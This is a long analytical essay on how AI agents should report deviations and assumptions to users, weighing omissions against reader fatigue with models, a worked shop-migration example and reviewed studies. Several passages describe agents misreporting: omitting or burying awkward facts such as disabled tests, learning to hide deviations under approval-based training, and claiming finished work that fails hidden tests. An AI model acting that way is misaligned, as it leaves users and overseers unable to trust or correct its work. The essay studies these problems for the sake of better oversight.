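The number of messages isn't the only problem, however. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a qualitative study, participants also blamed irrelevant or badly timed alerts. One described ignoring an alert that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for a different purpose. The same person said doctors would welcome a single alert saying that all of a patient's blood tests were back. Such an alert adds one message but saves the doctor from repeatedly checking for results. A single line about the total delay at the shop's checkout would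 work the same way.

### Whether supervising agents makes people worse at it

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame these failures on how companies design agents, and argue that the failures get worse with use. Users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goals, and it produces more material than they can follow. Repeated requests for approval tire them out. As the agent takes over more of the work, they get less practice at it and lose the skills they need to spot mistakes.

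Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop through training. Suppose a company trains an agent using users' approval as a sign that it did well. Tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, so training produces more of them, and users have even less reason to look closely. The agent could learn to leave out deviations that would have made users stop and think.

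One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts on the user's behalf, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives the objection some support. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Practice may explain part of the gain, but people do seem able to improve when someone shows them what they missed. However, users seldom find out what they missed. If the shop's accounts are slightly wrong and nobody notices, the owner will think it was fine to trust the report.

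Another objection is that better tools, such as clearer explanations and fuller logs, will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that users rarely study explanations in depth and that explanations can be wrong. They also want organizations to schedule breaks, rotate the people who supervise agents, and plant known errors in agents' output to see whether anyone catches them. Planting errors would make Anthropic's experiment a routine check.

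This position paper contains no new measurements. Results from the 1,053 testers support its claim about fatigue within a session. Its claim that people lose skills over months of working with agents rests largely on research into other kinds of automation and on users' own accounts. The training loop is a plausible mechanism, but Mitchell and colleagues don't demonstrate it.

### Reading the report at the end of a run

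Evidence about how people review a finished run is much more limited. Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Atlas*, interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents worked for under half an hour to more than 19 hours. The interviewees typically spent between half an hour and more than two hours making sense of a run, and all 12 had difficulty working out what the agent had decided and why. In a later experiment, 14 researchers each reviewed two finished runs, one in a standard chat workspace and one in Atlas, a tool that shows the agent's decisions as a branching tree. They rated the decisions as clearer and the review as less work in Atlas.

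The 12 interviewees put far more effort into a run than someone who clicks through prompts, but they had an unusually strong reason to understand the work because their own findings depended on it. They estimated the times themselves, and those times cover figures, code and documents as well as anything the agent wrote about what it had done. Asking the agent follow-up questions helps only partly. As Suh and colleagues point out, questions work when researchers know what they want to find, but a researcher returning to a long run may not know which of the agent's decisions mattered.

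Researchers have good data on how people respond to repeated prompts and reminders, including one study with more than a thousand testers and another with more than a million reminders, but little on how people read an agent's closing report in real work. Microsoft's experiments with traces and lists of assumptions come closer. None of the studies above recorded how far down a report users read or whether they acted on an item near the end. A version of Anthropic's experiment could test this by placing one material deviation at different points in reports of 5, 20 and 40 items. This would help estimate how likely the shop owner is to notice the public folder at item 23.

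## Weighing missed disclosures against reader fatigue

An agent deciding whether to mention a deviation has to weigh the harm of leaving the user uninformed against the harm of using up their attention. In the 1990s, designers of office software had to make a similar comparison to decide when a program should interrupt its user.

### When software should interrupt

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that scanned each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar.

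Horvitz's rule is that a program should act only if acting has a higher expected utility than doing nothing. There are four possible outcomes, because the program may act or not and the user may want the action or not. For an item in a report, "acting" means mentioning it. If p is the probability that the user wants to know, the two options are equally good at a threshold p*:

p* = cost of a needless mention / (cost of a needless mention + cost of an omission)

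If a needless mention does the user 1 point of harm and an omission does 9, the agent should mention anything with more than a 10% chance of being needed. If the user is deep in other work, a needless mention might do 3 points of harm, which raises the threshold to 25%. Horvitz added the option of asking the user, which gives two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the higher one.

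Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026), in *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, adapt this rule to coding agents. Their agent can notify the developer, ask a question, draft some work or stay silent, and it picks whichever has the highest expected benefit after subtracting the burden of the interruption. In one example, a payment provider announces that it will retire an old version of its interface in two weeks. The agent stays silent at first because the developer is busy with an unrelated incident. It speaks up once the developer starts changing the checkout code and automated checks show warnings about the old version.

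When an agent treats silence as an action, it can log the items it decided not to show so that someone can check whether it was right to withhold them. Bui and Evangelopoulos reviewed public documentation for five widely used coding agents and found no meaningful measure of interruption cost and no explicit option to stay silent. The agents may have undocumented features, and the paper is a proposal without measured results.

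Horvitz's rule only partly fits a closing report. The user expects the report and opens it when they like, so an extra item hardly interrupts them. It mostly takes their attention away from the other items, and how much that matters depends on what those items are.

*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999) comes closer to this situation because it considers combining several email alerts into one. It values the combined alert at the sum of the messages' values, minus a penalty for distraction that grows with the number of messages. Under this formula, a message belongs in the alert if its value exceeds the penalty it adds, however important the other messages are. But a reader may skim a longer list and miss the important messages.

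### A model of a report's value

The model below includes that effect. Its numbers and attention curve are invented, but it illustrates what the best length of a report depends on.

A report lists n items. The reader takes in each of them with the same probability, r(n), which falls as n grows. If the reader takes in item i, it is worth v_i, the loss they can expect to avoid (p × L). V is the total value of the listed items, and each item costs the reader c to read. The value of the report is then:

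G = r(n) × V − c × n

Suppose the agent considers adding item i. The longer report has n + 1 items and is worth r(n + 1) × (V + v_i) − c × (n + 1). Subtracting the value of the shorter report gives the change:

r(n + 1) × v_i − [r(n) − r(n + 1)] × V − c

The agent should add the item only if this is positive, which means:

r(n + 1) × v_i > [r(n) − r(n + 1)] × V + c

The left side is the new item's expected contribution. The right side combines two drawbacks of adding it, which are that the reader becomes slightly less likely to take in each item already on the list and spends time on the new one.

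The loss grows with V, so an agent with serious deviations to report should be stricter about including minor ones than an agent with little to report. The formula from Horvitz and colleagues doesn't have this feature.

### The shop's 40 deviations

To apply the model to the shop, we replace the euro estimates with round point values. The deleted table (A), the public folder (B) and the disabled tests (C) are worth 100 points each, and the time zone (D) and the rounding rule (E) are worth 60 each. The other 35 deviations are worth 1 point each, which brings the total to 455.

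Let r(n) = 1/(1 + n/10) and c = 0. The reader then has a 91% chance of taking in a single item, a 50% chance of taking in each of ten items, and a 20% chance of taking in each of 40.

| Items in the report | Chance of taking in each | Total value listed (V) | Value of the report (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 77% | 300 | 231 |
| A to E | 67% | 420 | 280 |
| A to E and one trivial item | 63% | 421 | 263 |
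| All 40 | 20% | 455 | 91 |

The best report lists five items. Adding one trivial item lowers its value by 17 points, and the full list has about a third of the value of the five-item report.

If we use this curve and ignore the effort of reading, a new item has to be worth more than V/(n + 10), a tenth of the report's current value. Once the agent has listed A to C, the threshold is 23 points, and D and E are both well above it. After all five, the threshold is 28 points, far more than any of the trivial items is worth.

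With the original euro estimates, the best report leaves out the rounding rule (E), even though it is worth 400 times as much as a trivial item. Including it would add €53 but lose €186, because the reader would pay less attention to the other four items, which are worth €3,910 together. However, this result depends on the curve. If the reader had a more than 90% chance of taking in each of five items, instead of 67%, the rounding rule would belong in the report.

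### When no item stands out

Suppose instead that the same 455 points are spread evenly, so that each of the 40 deviations is worth about 11. Listing all of them is still worth 91, but listing five is worth only about 38. Adding an item of average value always makes the report worth more, because the item only has to exceed V/(n + 10), which is always less than the average, V/n. The agent should therefore list just a few deviations when those few account for most of the value, but a short report loses most of the value when many deviations matter about equally.

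The result also depends on how attention falls as the list grows. With the curve above, a reader takes in a smaller share of a longer list but more items in total: 3.3 out of five, and 8 out of 40. Some readers would give up on a long list instead. If r(n) = e^(−n/10), a reader takes in the most items, 3.7, from a ten-item list and only 0.7 from a list of 40. If value is spread evenly, the best report then has ten items and is worth 42 points, while the full list is worth 8. With the original, uneven values, a five-item report is still best under both curves.

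Reading time further weakens the case for the full list. If we subtract 2 points for the time it takes to read each item, then under the first curve the evenly spread list of 40 is worth 11 points and the list of five is worth 28.

In the original example, listing everything could make sense if the reader were very patient. With a curve of the same shape that fell more slowly, the trivial items would belong in the report if the reader had a more than 91% chance of taking in each of 40 items.

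Nobody seems to have measured how concentrated the value is in real reports, but there is related evidence on the questions agents ask users. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian et al., 2026) tested eight language models on customer-service tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Each session's score was its task reward minus λ times its attention cost, where λ is the reward a user would give up to avoid one unit of cost. Every question added a base amount to the attention cost, and questions that were hard to read or unnecessary added more.

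Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session on average. Limits of one to three questions reduced the demand on attention by 36–73%, while the agents kept 86–94% of their reward. This suggests that a few questions were much more useful than the rest. But the agents would have earned some of that reward without asking anything, so the 86–94% range overstates how much of the benefit of asking remained under the limits.

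Under a limit, an agent also has to choose which questions to ask. When Zhang and colleagues had agents check each proposed question against a memory of the user's earlier answers, the demand on the user's attention fell by another 13% with little loss of reward. An agent could similarly check its draft report and remove items the user already knows about.

### Readers who start at the top

In the model, readers spread their attention evenly over the list, but many people probably start at the top and stop at some point. Suppose a reader always takes in the first item and has a 10% chance of stopping after each one. Adding an item at the bottom then doesn't lower the chance that the reader takes in the items above it.

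If the agent sorts the shop's deviations by value, highest first, the five-item report is worth 354 points to this reader and the full list of 40 is worth 360. The full list is worth about 112 on average in random order, and 19 with the trivial items first. The owner has a 10% chance of reading about the public folder at item 23.

So for this reader, order matters far more than length. The full list also loses its advantage over the five-item report if seeing 40 items makes the owner just 2% less likely to start reading.

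An agent can also make important items stand out without moving or removing anything. In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, Horvitz and Barry (1995) describe their work on screens for NASA engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems. They measured the value of showing data by how much it was expected to improve the engineers' decisions, minus the harm from the delay caused by reading it.

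Their program could use this measure to hide data. More cautiously, it could display everything and highlight only the most valuable readings, adjusting the number to the amount of data and the urgency of the decision. Engineers could then still see any reading the program had misjudged.

### When the agent's estimates are wrong

An agent that selects items will sometimes choose the wrong ones. Suppose it rates the public folder as trivial and lists only A, C, D and E. The report is then worth 229 points instead of 280, still far more than the full list's 91. Under the original curve, any five items worth more than 137 points together beat the full list, so the agent could miss more than two-thirds of the value and still do better than if it listed everything.

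This makes selection look safer than it is. The owner has a 20% chance of noticing the folder in the full list, but no chance with the selective report. If the agent repeats the same mistake every week, the owner will never learn of the problem from selective reports. With full weekly lists of 40 items and an independent 20% chance each time, the owner would have an 89% chance of noticing it within ten weeks.

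The value of an item also depends on who is reading. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers and label the risk of 125 agent actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 of the actions safe, while the "cautious" one labeled only 45 safe. Overall agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers were simulated, and Turan deliberately chose many difficult cases, but human readers could easily differ this much in the risk they accept.

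Adding up the values can introduce another error. Horvitz and colleagues warned that a sum may overestimate the value of several messages, since they may be about the same thing. If the owner would restore the old database after reading about either the time zone or the rounding rule, the second item adds less than its 60 points. (Small deviations that only matter together have the opposite problem.)

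### When missing an item could be a disaster

If leaving out a deviation could be catastrophic, whether an agent should list every deviation depends on whether it knows which one is dangerous.

If the agent does know, a shorter report scores higher in the model. Suppose the deleted table is worth 10,000 points instead of 100. A report that mentions only the table is then worth 9,091 points, and adding the public folder reduces that to 8,417. The agent should still report the folder. The model gives this result because it puts every item in the same list, but a real agent could send a separate message about the table or, better, ask before deleting it.

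Under the model, an agent that doesn't know where the danger is should write a longer report. Suppose each of the 35 apparently trivial deviations has a 0.3% chance of being worth 10,000 points. Its expected value is about 31 points, just above the bar of 28, so all of them belong in the report. But the owner would still have only a 20% chance of taking in the one that turned out to be disastrous. As with the renamed columns, the agent would do better to investigate first.

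Turan found a similar tension in a simulation of a guard that decides which actions to send to a human for approval. The penalty was 50 points for letting the most dangerous kind of action through and 1 point for stopping a safe one. As long as the reviewer never tired, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send nearly everything.

Turan then limited the simulated reviewer's capacity. The reviewer was perfectly reliable up to that limit, then became two percentage points less reliable with each review, down to 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when the guard sent only 64% of actions. Turan points out that this pattern follows from the assumption that reviewers tire and isn't evidence about real people. The simulation does show that even when missing something would do great harm, that alone isn't enough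 to justify showing people everything.

### Fatigue from earlier reports

An owner who has received 40-item reports for months may skim the next one even if it contains a single item. If they have only a 20% chance of taking in that item, a report that mentions just the public folder is worth 20 points, instead of the 91 it would be worth with a fresh reader. An agent that chooses the best length for each report separately will overlook this effect, so its reports will tend to be too long.

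Weather forecasters have a similar problem with false alarms. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) changes a standard model of forecast value so that people's willingness to act on a warning depends on the false-alarm rate. In such a model, the probability at which forecasters issue a warning affects how many people respond to later warnings. In a report, the equivalent of a false alarm is an item that the user reads and finds irrelevant.

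*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for accumulated fatigue when deciding whether an AI system should hand a decision to a person. In its model, a person's performance rises with workload to a peak and then declines. Only the tasks that the system hands over count toward the workload. If report readers behaved this way, very rare reports could also be a problem, because readers would be out of practice.

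It's unclear how much fatigue carries over from one report to the next. The drop that Anthropic measured within a session of dozens of prompts may not apply to people who read one report a week, and the New York clinicians' response to most new reminders didn't decline over time.

### What economists know about overload

In standard decision theory, free information can't make a decision worse, because the decision maker can always ignore it. Economists have therefore asked when leaving information out can help a reader.

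In *Optimal Attention Management* (2020), Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei studied a sender who wants the reader to make good decisions but gives no weight to the reader's effort, much like an agent that sets c to zero. The reader does weigh that effort when deciding what to study and what to ignore. If there are only two possibilities, such as a folder being public or private, the sender should always provide full information. With three or more, the reader may skimp on the distinctions that matter most, and the sender can sometimes improve the decision by withholding some information.

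This supports the idea that an honest agent can help its user by leaving things out. But in one example from Lipnowski and colleagues, a teacher gets the best results by presenting some clear-cut answers as uncertain. An agent that described a known fault as uncertain would mislead its user, and the model doesn't account for the trust the user would lose on finding out.

Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, examined what happens when many senders compete for the same person's attention. In her model, consumers benefit at first as it becomes cheaper for firms to contact them, because they hear about more good offers. Then firms with worse offers join in. Eventually the good offers are so hard to find that consumers stop looking for them, read fewer messages and make worse choices. Each firm ignores how much harder its message makes it to find the others. (Persson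 also shows that a firm may flood consumers with information on purpose to hide an unwelcome fact.)

Well-meaning agents could cause the same problem. Suppose two agents each send the shop owner a five-item report worth 420 points, and the owner's attention depends on the total of ten items. One agent considers adding an item worth 30 points. This would raise the value of its own report by 4 points but lower the value of the other agent's report by 10. If the agent counts only its own report, it will add the item and leave the owner worse off.

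Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyzed this kind of conflict for questions. In their model, several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. They proved that no ranking that scores each agent's question separately is optimal in general, because the best question to answer first depends on all the others waiting.

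Their solution is a central controller that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its costs were on average 0.07% above the lowest possible, and 18–31% below those of three common rules for deciding when to ask. The person in this model is sometimes busy but never gets tired or overlooks a question. A controller for reports would also need an estimate of how quickly the reader's attention falls as the reports get longer.

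## Listing every assumption and change

The simplest rule is for the agent to report every deviation it knows about. Nobody then has to set a threshold or estimate what the user would lose by not knowing. OpenAI's guidance for GPT-6.2 comes close. For unsupervised work, it suggests telling the model to flag "any assumptions or decisions" to the user, without setting a minimum importance. Read literally, this includes the choice of every variable name. OpenAI probably expects the model to use some judgment, but then the model sets the threshold itself.

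The attention model favors a short report over a full list when a few deviations account for most of the value. But someone has to identify those few, and the case for a full list starts with doubts about whether the agent can.

### Guesses that don't look important

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues at Microsoft Research asked a web agent to compare ticket prices for a family visiting two Seattle attractions. The agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington State when it used the children's museum's website, which shows all its prices on one page. On the aquarium's website, where residents must tick a box, it consistently assumed that they lived elsewhere. The agent's assumption about where the family lived therefore depended on the design of the page. An agent that takes the easiest path through a website is unlikely to rate its choice as important, or even to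 notice that it made one.

Users also differ in what they will accept. In the same research, one participant asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found five out of six, and thought that was "probably good enough". A caterer compiling a menu might want all six. Several participants changed their goals after seeing some results, so a deviation that was trivial at the start of a run may matter by the end.

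Small choices can also determine the answer. For *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), researchers gave AI agents a dataset and a hypothesis and let them choose how to clean the data, how to handle missing values and which statistical method to use. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), which discusses the results, the agents' conclusions varied about as much as those of human analysts in similar studies. Yet 86% of the agents' reports passed an independent AI review of their methods. Defensible choices can therefore change the conclusion without giving a reviewer a mistake to find.

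The researchers also tried to sort the agents' choices into fixed categories, but about a third of the 1,120 items they recovered didn't fit. In one example, a choice that the categories didn't cover shifted the conclusion. This is a problem for any rule that tells an agent in advance which kinds of deviation to report. It supports listing everything less strongly, because a reader would still have to spot the decisive choice among the others.

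### Less room for convenient omissions

A threshold lets the agent decide what to leave out, and it could omit whatever makes its work look bad, even without intending to deceive. If training rewards reports that users approve of, as Mitchell and colleagues fear, an agent may gradually learn to classify awkward facts as unimportant.

Suppose the shop's agent only has to report "important" deviations and doesn't mention the three disabled tests (C). It may have judged them unimportant, so the owner would find it hard to prove that it broke the rule. If the agent has to report every deviation, the omission breaks the rule whatever the agent thought. A simple program could catch it by comparing the tests that ran before and after the migration. Developers could use the same check in training without deciding how much each omission mattered.

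The check works best for actions that leave a record, such as changes to files and settings. It works less well for assumptions, because there is no independent list to compare them with. Requiring the agent to list everything makes it harder to omit a deviation but not much harder to bury one, because the agent still chooses the wording and order. It could report the disabled tests as "Adjusted the test configuration", which arguably covers them, or describe them clearly but only at item 31.

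### A list for later, or for another model

A list can be useful even if nobody reads it from top to bottom. If the shop's February accounts don't match its invoices, the owner can search Monday's list for "time" or "rounding" and find two likely causes within a minute. Without the list, someone would have to search the trace or the code for them.

Another model can also read the whole list without skimming the later items, and it may have information that the first agent lacked. For example, a model with access to the accountant's software could notice that a renamed column will break the quarterly import.

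However, the entries need enough detail to support this. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a label like "selected tool A" records the outcome but not the alternatives, constraints or evidence behind it. A useful entry on the time zone would record that the old database didn't specify one, that the agent chose UTC over Berlin time, and that it didn't check which was right.

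### The price of an aquarium ticket

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people check an agent's work. Each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had used agents before. The agent was Magentic-UI, which controls a web browser and displays its plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as busy users might. One task was to calculate how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits.

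Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. The most common reason was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six participants, and only three of them noticed, but those three didn't get the right answer either. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and participants who realized this differed on whether to use the average, the highest or the weekend price.

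Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family came from outside Washington. The agent had prompted one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, which the agent failed to provide.

Some made-up prices show how much such guesses can matter. Suppose the two-year-old gets in free, so the family needs three tickets per visit and 12 in total. If the agent's estimate of the youth price is $5 too high, it overstates the cost of daily tickets by $20. If residents pay $8 less per ticket, the wrong assumption about where the family lives adds another $96 to the error. Together, the two errors could easily reverse the advice on whether to buy the passes.

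Anyone who read the trace could have found the estimated price. But participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive, and many concentrated on the final answer or looked deeper only when something seemed odd, which a plausible ticket price doesn't. This is evidence against relying on a complete record of actions, but a list of assumptions could have disclosed the estimate in one line: "I couldn't find the youth price, so I estimated it."

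### Three ways to summarize a run

The second study tested such a list. Participants looked at finished runs and decided whether the agent's answer was correct, with the full trace and one of three summaries available. The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. The citation summary explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The specification had a checklist of requirements the answer had to meet and then a list of the agent's assumptions, such as that the family wouldn't bring guests to a museum.

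| Summary | Accuracy, all answers | Accuracy, wrong answers only | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 77% | 65% | 525 seconds |
| Citation | 63% | 52% | 390 seconds |
| Flowchart | 57% | 39% | 391 seconds |

Participants were most accurate with the specification, but they took over two minutes longer than with either alternative. They also went back to the full trace more often, because they found it hard to connect separate requirements and assumptions to what the agent had done. With the flowchart, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the steps looked reasonable, even though the agent had carried out one of them badly.

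The percentages correspond to 27, 22 and 20 correct judgments out of 35, so the specification led the citation summary by five judgments. Each summary also had its own three tasks, so the study can't separate the quality of a summary from the difficulty of its tasks. One unusually hard task would affect a third of a summary's results. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study.

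### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked the requirements and assumptions to the matching parts of the trace. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether the agent had, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. This time, the researchers balanced the order of tasks and interfaces across participants.

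| Measure | Trace only | Trace with lists | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g is an effect size, which measures a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

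g = (new average − old average) / standard deviation × correction for small samples

Participants who caught a wrong answer took about 41 seconds less with the new interface. The standard deviation, or typical spread, of these times was about 62 seconds. Dividing −41 by 62 gives about −0.67, and the correction brings this to −0.65. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, whatever the sign. Effect sizes let readers compare seconds and confidence ratings on one scale, but they don't show whether a difference matters in practice or whether chance produced it.

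With 12 participants, the confidence intervals are very wide. The data on time are consistent with anything from a slight slowdown to a large improvement. The data on accuracy are consistent with anything from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study found no clear improvement in accuracy but can't rule one out. The increase in misplaced confidence is the largest of the three effects, but its interval only just excludes zero.

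We can also work out the number of judgments in each group from the published averages. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the lists and 13 of 24 without them, so the lists didn't help them catch more errors in this sample. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants had wrongly rejected when they had only the trace. The result on misplaced confidence is based only on the 11 errors that participants missed with each interface.

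The study's design may have hidden a benefit. Participants could use a web browser, and many did the task themselves, which would have narrowed the gap between the interfaces. Several said the assumptions would be more useful in everyday life, where there is often no single correct answer. Three participants disagreed with listed assumptions and would have changed them for their own purposes, but the study didn't count this as a success.

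The lists were also better in some ways than a real agent's would be, because the researchers wrote them by hand. A model-generated list could leave out assumptions or invent them. The handwritten lists still followed the agent's account where it was false, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met got a green check mark.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found a similar pattern with a tool that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and highlights the relevant passages. Among 14 participants, accuracy was 82% with the tool and 75% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants answered correctly, they took about 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without it. Their average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7 with the tool. Higher confidence is reasonable if people have seen better evidence, but in both studies it rose more clearly than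 accuracy did.

### A standing record of decisions

An agent can also keep a record that the user consults and edits during the work, instead of presenting a list at the end. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant built around such a record, called the Decision Bank.

The programmer enters a goal, such as controlling who can see which papers on a conference website. Aporia then asks yes-or-no questions, for example whether to hide reviewers' names from authors. It shows five at a time, because more than that overwhelmed people in early trials. Each question comes with arguments for both answers and links to the relevant code. The answers go into the Decision Bank, where the programmer can change them or add decisions that Aporia didn't ask about. Aporia writes tests for each decision, then the code.

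In the study, 14 programmers each spent 25 minutes on one task with Aporia and 25 minutes on another with Claude Code. Both tools used the same model. Participants then described the rules their software followed, without access to the code, and the researchers compared these descriptions with what the code did. One participant believed that users with no connection to a paper could see nothing, but those users could open its PDF. The shop owner would have the same kind of mistaken belief about the public folder (B).

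On average, 4.7% of the rules participants described were wrong when they used Aporia, compared with 12.1% when they used Claude Code. After adjusting for the task and the order of the tools, Kasibatla and colleagues estimated that such errors were 79% less likely with Aporia. The study had few participants, so the size of the reduction is uncertain (95% interval: 45% to 92%). Participants also made about three times as many decisions with Aporia, but did not report that it was more demanding.

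This is the best evidence that a list of decisions can give users a more accurate picture of an agent's work, which is the purpose of a report. But the Decision Bank mostly holds decisions the programmer made, and people probably remember their own answers better than an agent's notes on what it decided without them. The study also can't separate the effect of the record from that of the questions. It required the programmer to be present, but the shop's owner was away for the weekend.

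Even then, the process depended on participants' attention. One admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some questions, and 11 of the 14 said they didn't always engage with the tests. Participants went back to the Decision Bank more readily, which Kasibatla and colleagues attribute to how easy it was to skim. The researchers also warn that the agent may not ask about an important decision, which then goes unrecorded unless the programmer thinks of it.

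An unattended agent can keep a simpler log. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a file called DECISIONS.md, in which each entry gives the context of a decision, the choice, the alternatives and the consequences. The next agent to work on the project can read it too. *Lore* (2026) warns that separate files of this kind tend to go out of date as the code changes. They also usually cover large choices, such as which database to use, although small choices about how to write the code are far more numerous and get lost most often. *Lore* proposes putting the reasoning in the commit message, a note that programmers attach to each saved change. The note stays with the change it explains, but it can't show whether a later change has made it obsolete.

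### How long a full list would be

The most obvious objection to an exhaustive report is its length. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) examined 180 short programs that a language model had written from vague instructions. The programs averaged about 11 lines and 3.8 assumptions. For example, a seven-line program to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target relied on the assumptions that the user wanted the numbers' positions rather than the numbers themselves, that only one pair would fit, that an empty list was the right response if none did, and that speed mattered more than memory.

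At that rate, 1,000 lines of code would contain about 350 assumptions. The number is probably lower for a large project, because existing code and conventions settle many questions, but it could still be far more than anyone would read.

Defenders of the exhaustive report can reply that length matters less if nobody has to read the whole list, because the owner can search it, ask another model about it, or start from a summary that links to the details. This is a good reply, but it changes the proposal, because a list that the owner consults only when something goes wrong is a record rather than a report. Someone still has to decide what to tell the owner.

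A better definition of what counts as an item would also shorten the list. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that recording every fragment of a model's output yields thousands of events with no clear decisions among them. Wu counts something as an assumption only if the instruction doesn't state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and a realistic alternative would also satisfy the instruction but make the code behave differently in at least one case. The shop's agent could then leave out formatting and the names of internal variables. It would still have to list the rounding rule (E) and the renamed columns, because renaming columns affects any outside program that reads the table.

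This definition is useful because it depends on whether a choice changes what the software does, not on how much the owner would care. An agent can often test for such a change by running the code. It would need a separate rule for skipped steps and for actions such as opening the salary file, which may not change what the software does.

### When a tidy list reassures too much

Another objection, suggested by the third Microsoft study, is that an orderly list may persuade people that someone has checked the work. One participant concluded that the results were correct because the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense. Another predicted that they would check only some of a long list of requirements but would still be glad to have it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks contributed to the misplaced confidence.

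If so, part of the problem comes from the format rather than from disclosing assumptions. In the second study, participants valued the specification partly because it showed what the agent could not find. An agent could leave out check marks, or use them only where something other than the agent had confirmed the result.

The third study compared the list of assumptions with a full trace and screenshots. Without the list, though, most users would see a short report, which can also create false confidence. None of the three Microsoft studies compared a list of assumptions with a short report that listed none, so they don't show which is more misleading.

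A short list can also mislead. Two participants in the third study suspected that details were missing when they saw few or no assumptions, but other users might take an almost empty list to mean that the agent had made very few.

### Assumptions the agent doesn't know about

An agent can't list an assumption it doesn't know it made. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a research agent that searched an archive for records from a particular year. The database held 4,772 matching documents, but the search tool returned at most 20, and its output began with "Found 20 document(s)". The agent had no way to see the limit, so it reviewed the 20 documents and carried on as if there were no others.

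Migrations are especially prone to this problem because old software often contains rules that nobody wrote down as rules. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (2026), an agent moved an old business system to new code. It carried over the explicit checks but dropped conditions hidden in optional settings and database queries, such as a filter that admitted only records with an ID above zero. An agent that doesn't recognize such a filter as a rule has no reason to report dropping it.

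Asking the agent to look again may not help much. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gave ten coding agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the code from the previous ones. Agents often submitted work as finished because it passed their own tests, but it failed hidden tests. Models asked whether a finished piece of code was correct were right only 53% of the time. These were mistakes in meeting a specification rather than undisclosed assumptions, but an agent that can't recognize faulty work will also have trouble listing what is wrong with it.

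A list of the deviations an agent knows about is useful even if there are others, which a selective report would miss too. But an exhaustive report, unlike a selective one, appears to be complete. The heading "Deviations I am aware of" is more accurate than "All deviations", although a busy reader may not notice the difference.

A second model can find some of what the first one missed. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, tested a tool called Sidecar that reads an agent's work in progress and points out choices the user's instructions didn't cover. Six of the 16 participants discovered unwanted decisions this way before the agent had finished, and some realized how much their instructions had left open. Participants also rated the work as more mentally demanding with Sidecar (5 out of 7) than without it (2.5). Sidecar also suggested new ideas, so the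 listed decisions may account for only part of the extra effort. One designer had no use for items about an algorithm and would have preferred to know where the agent had got its fonts and spacing.

Models also make mistakes when listing assumptions. In Wu's tests, the best combination of openly available models scored 0.66 on a scale where 1 means finding every assumption in the reference list and proposing no others. The models were small and are now old, so current ones would probably do better. The score measures agreement with a list that came mostly from another model, and developers checked the assumptions for only 30 of the 180 programs.

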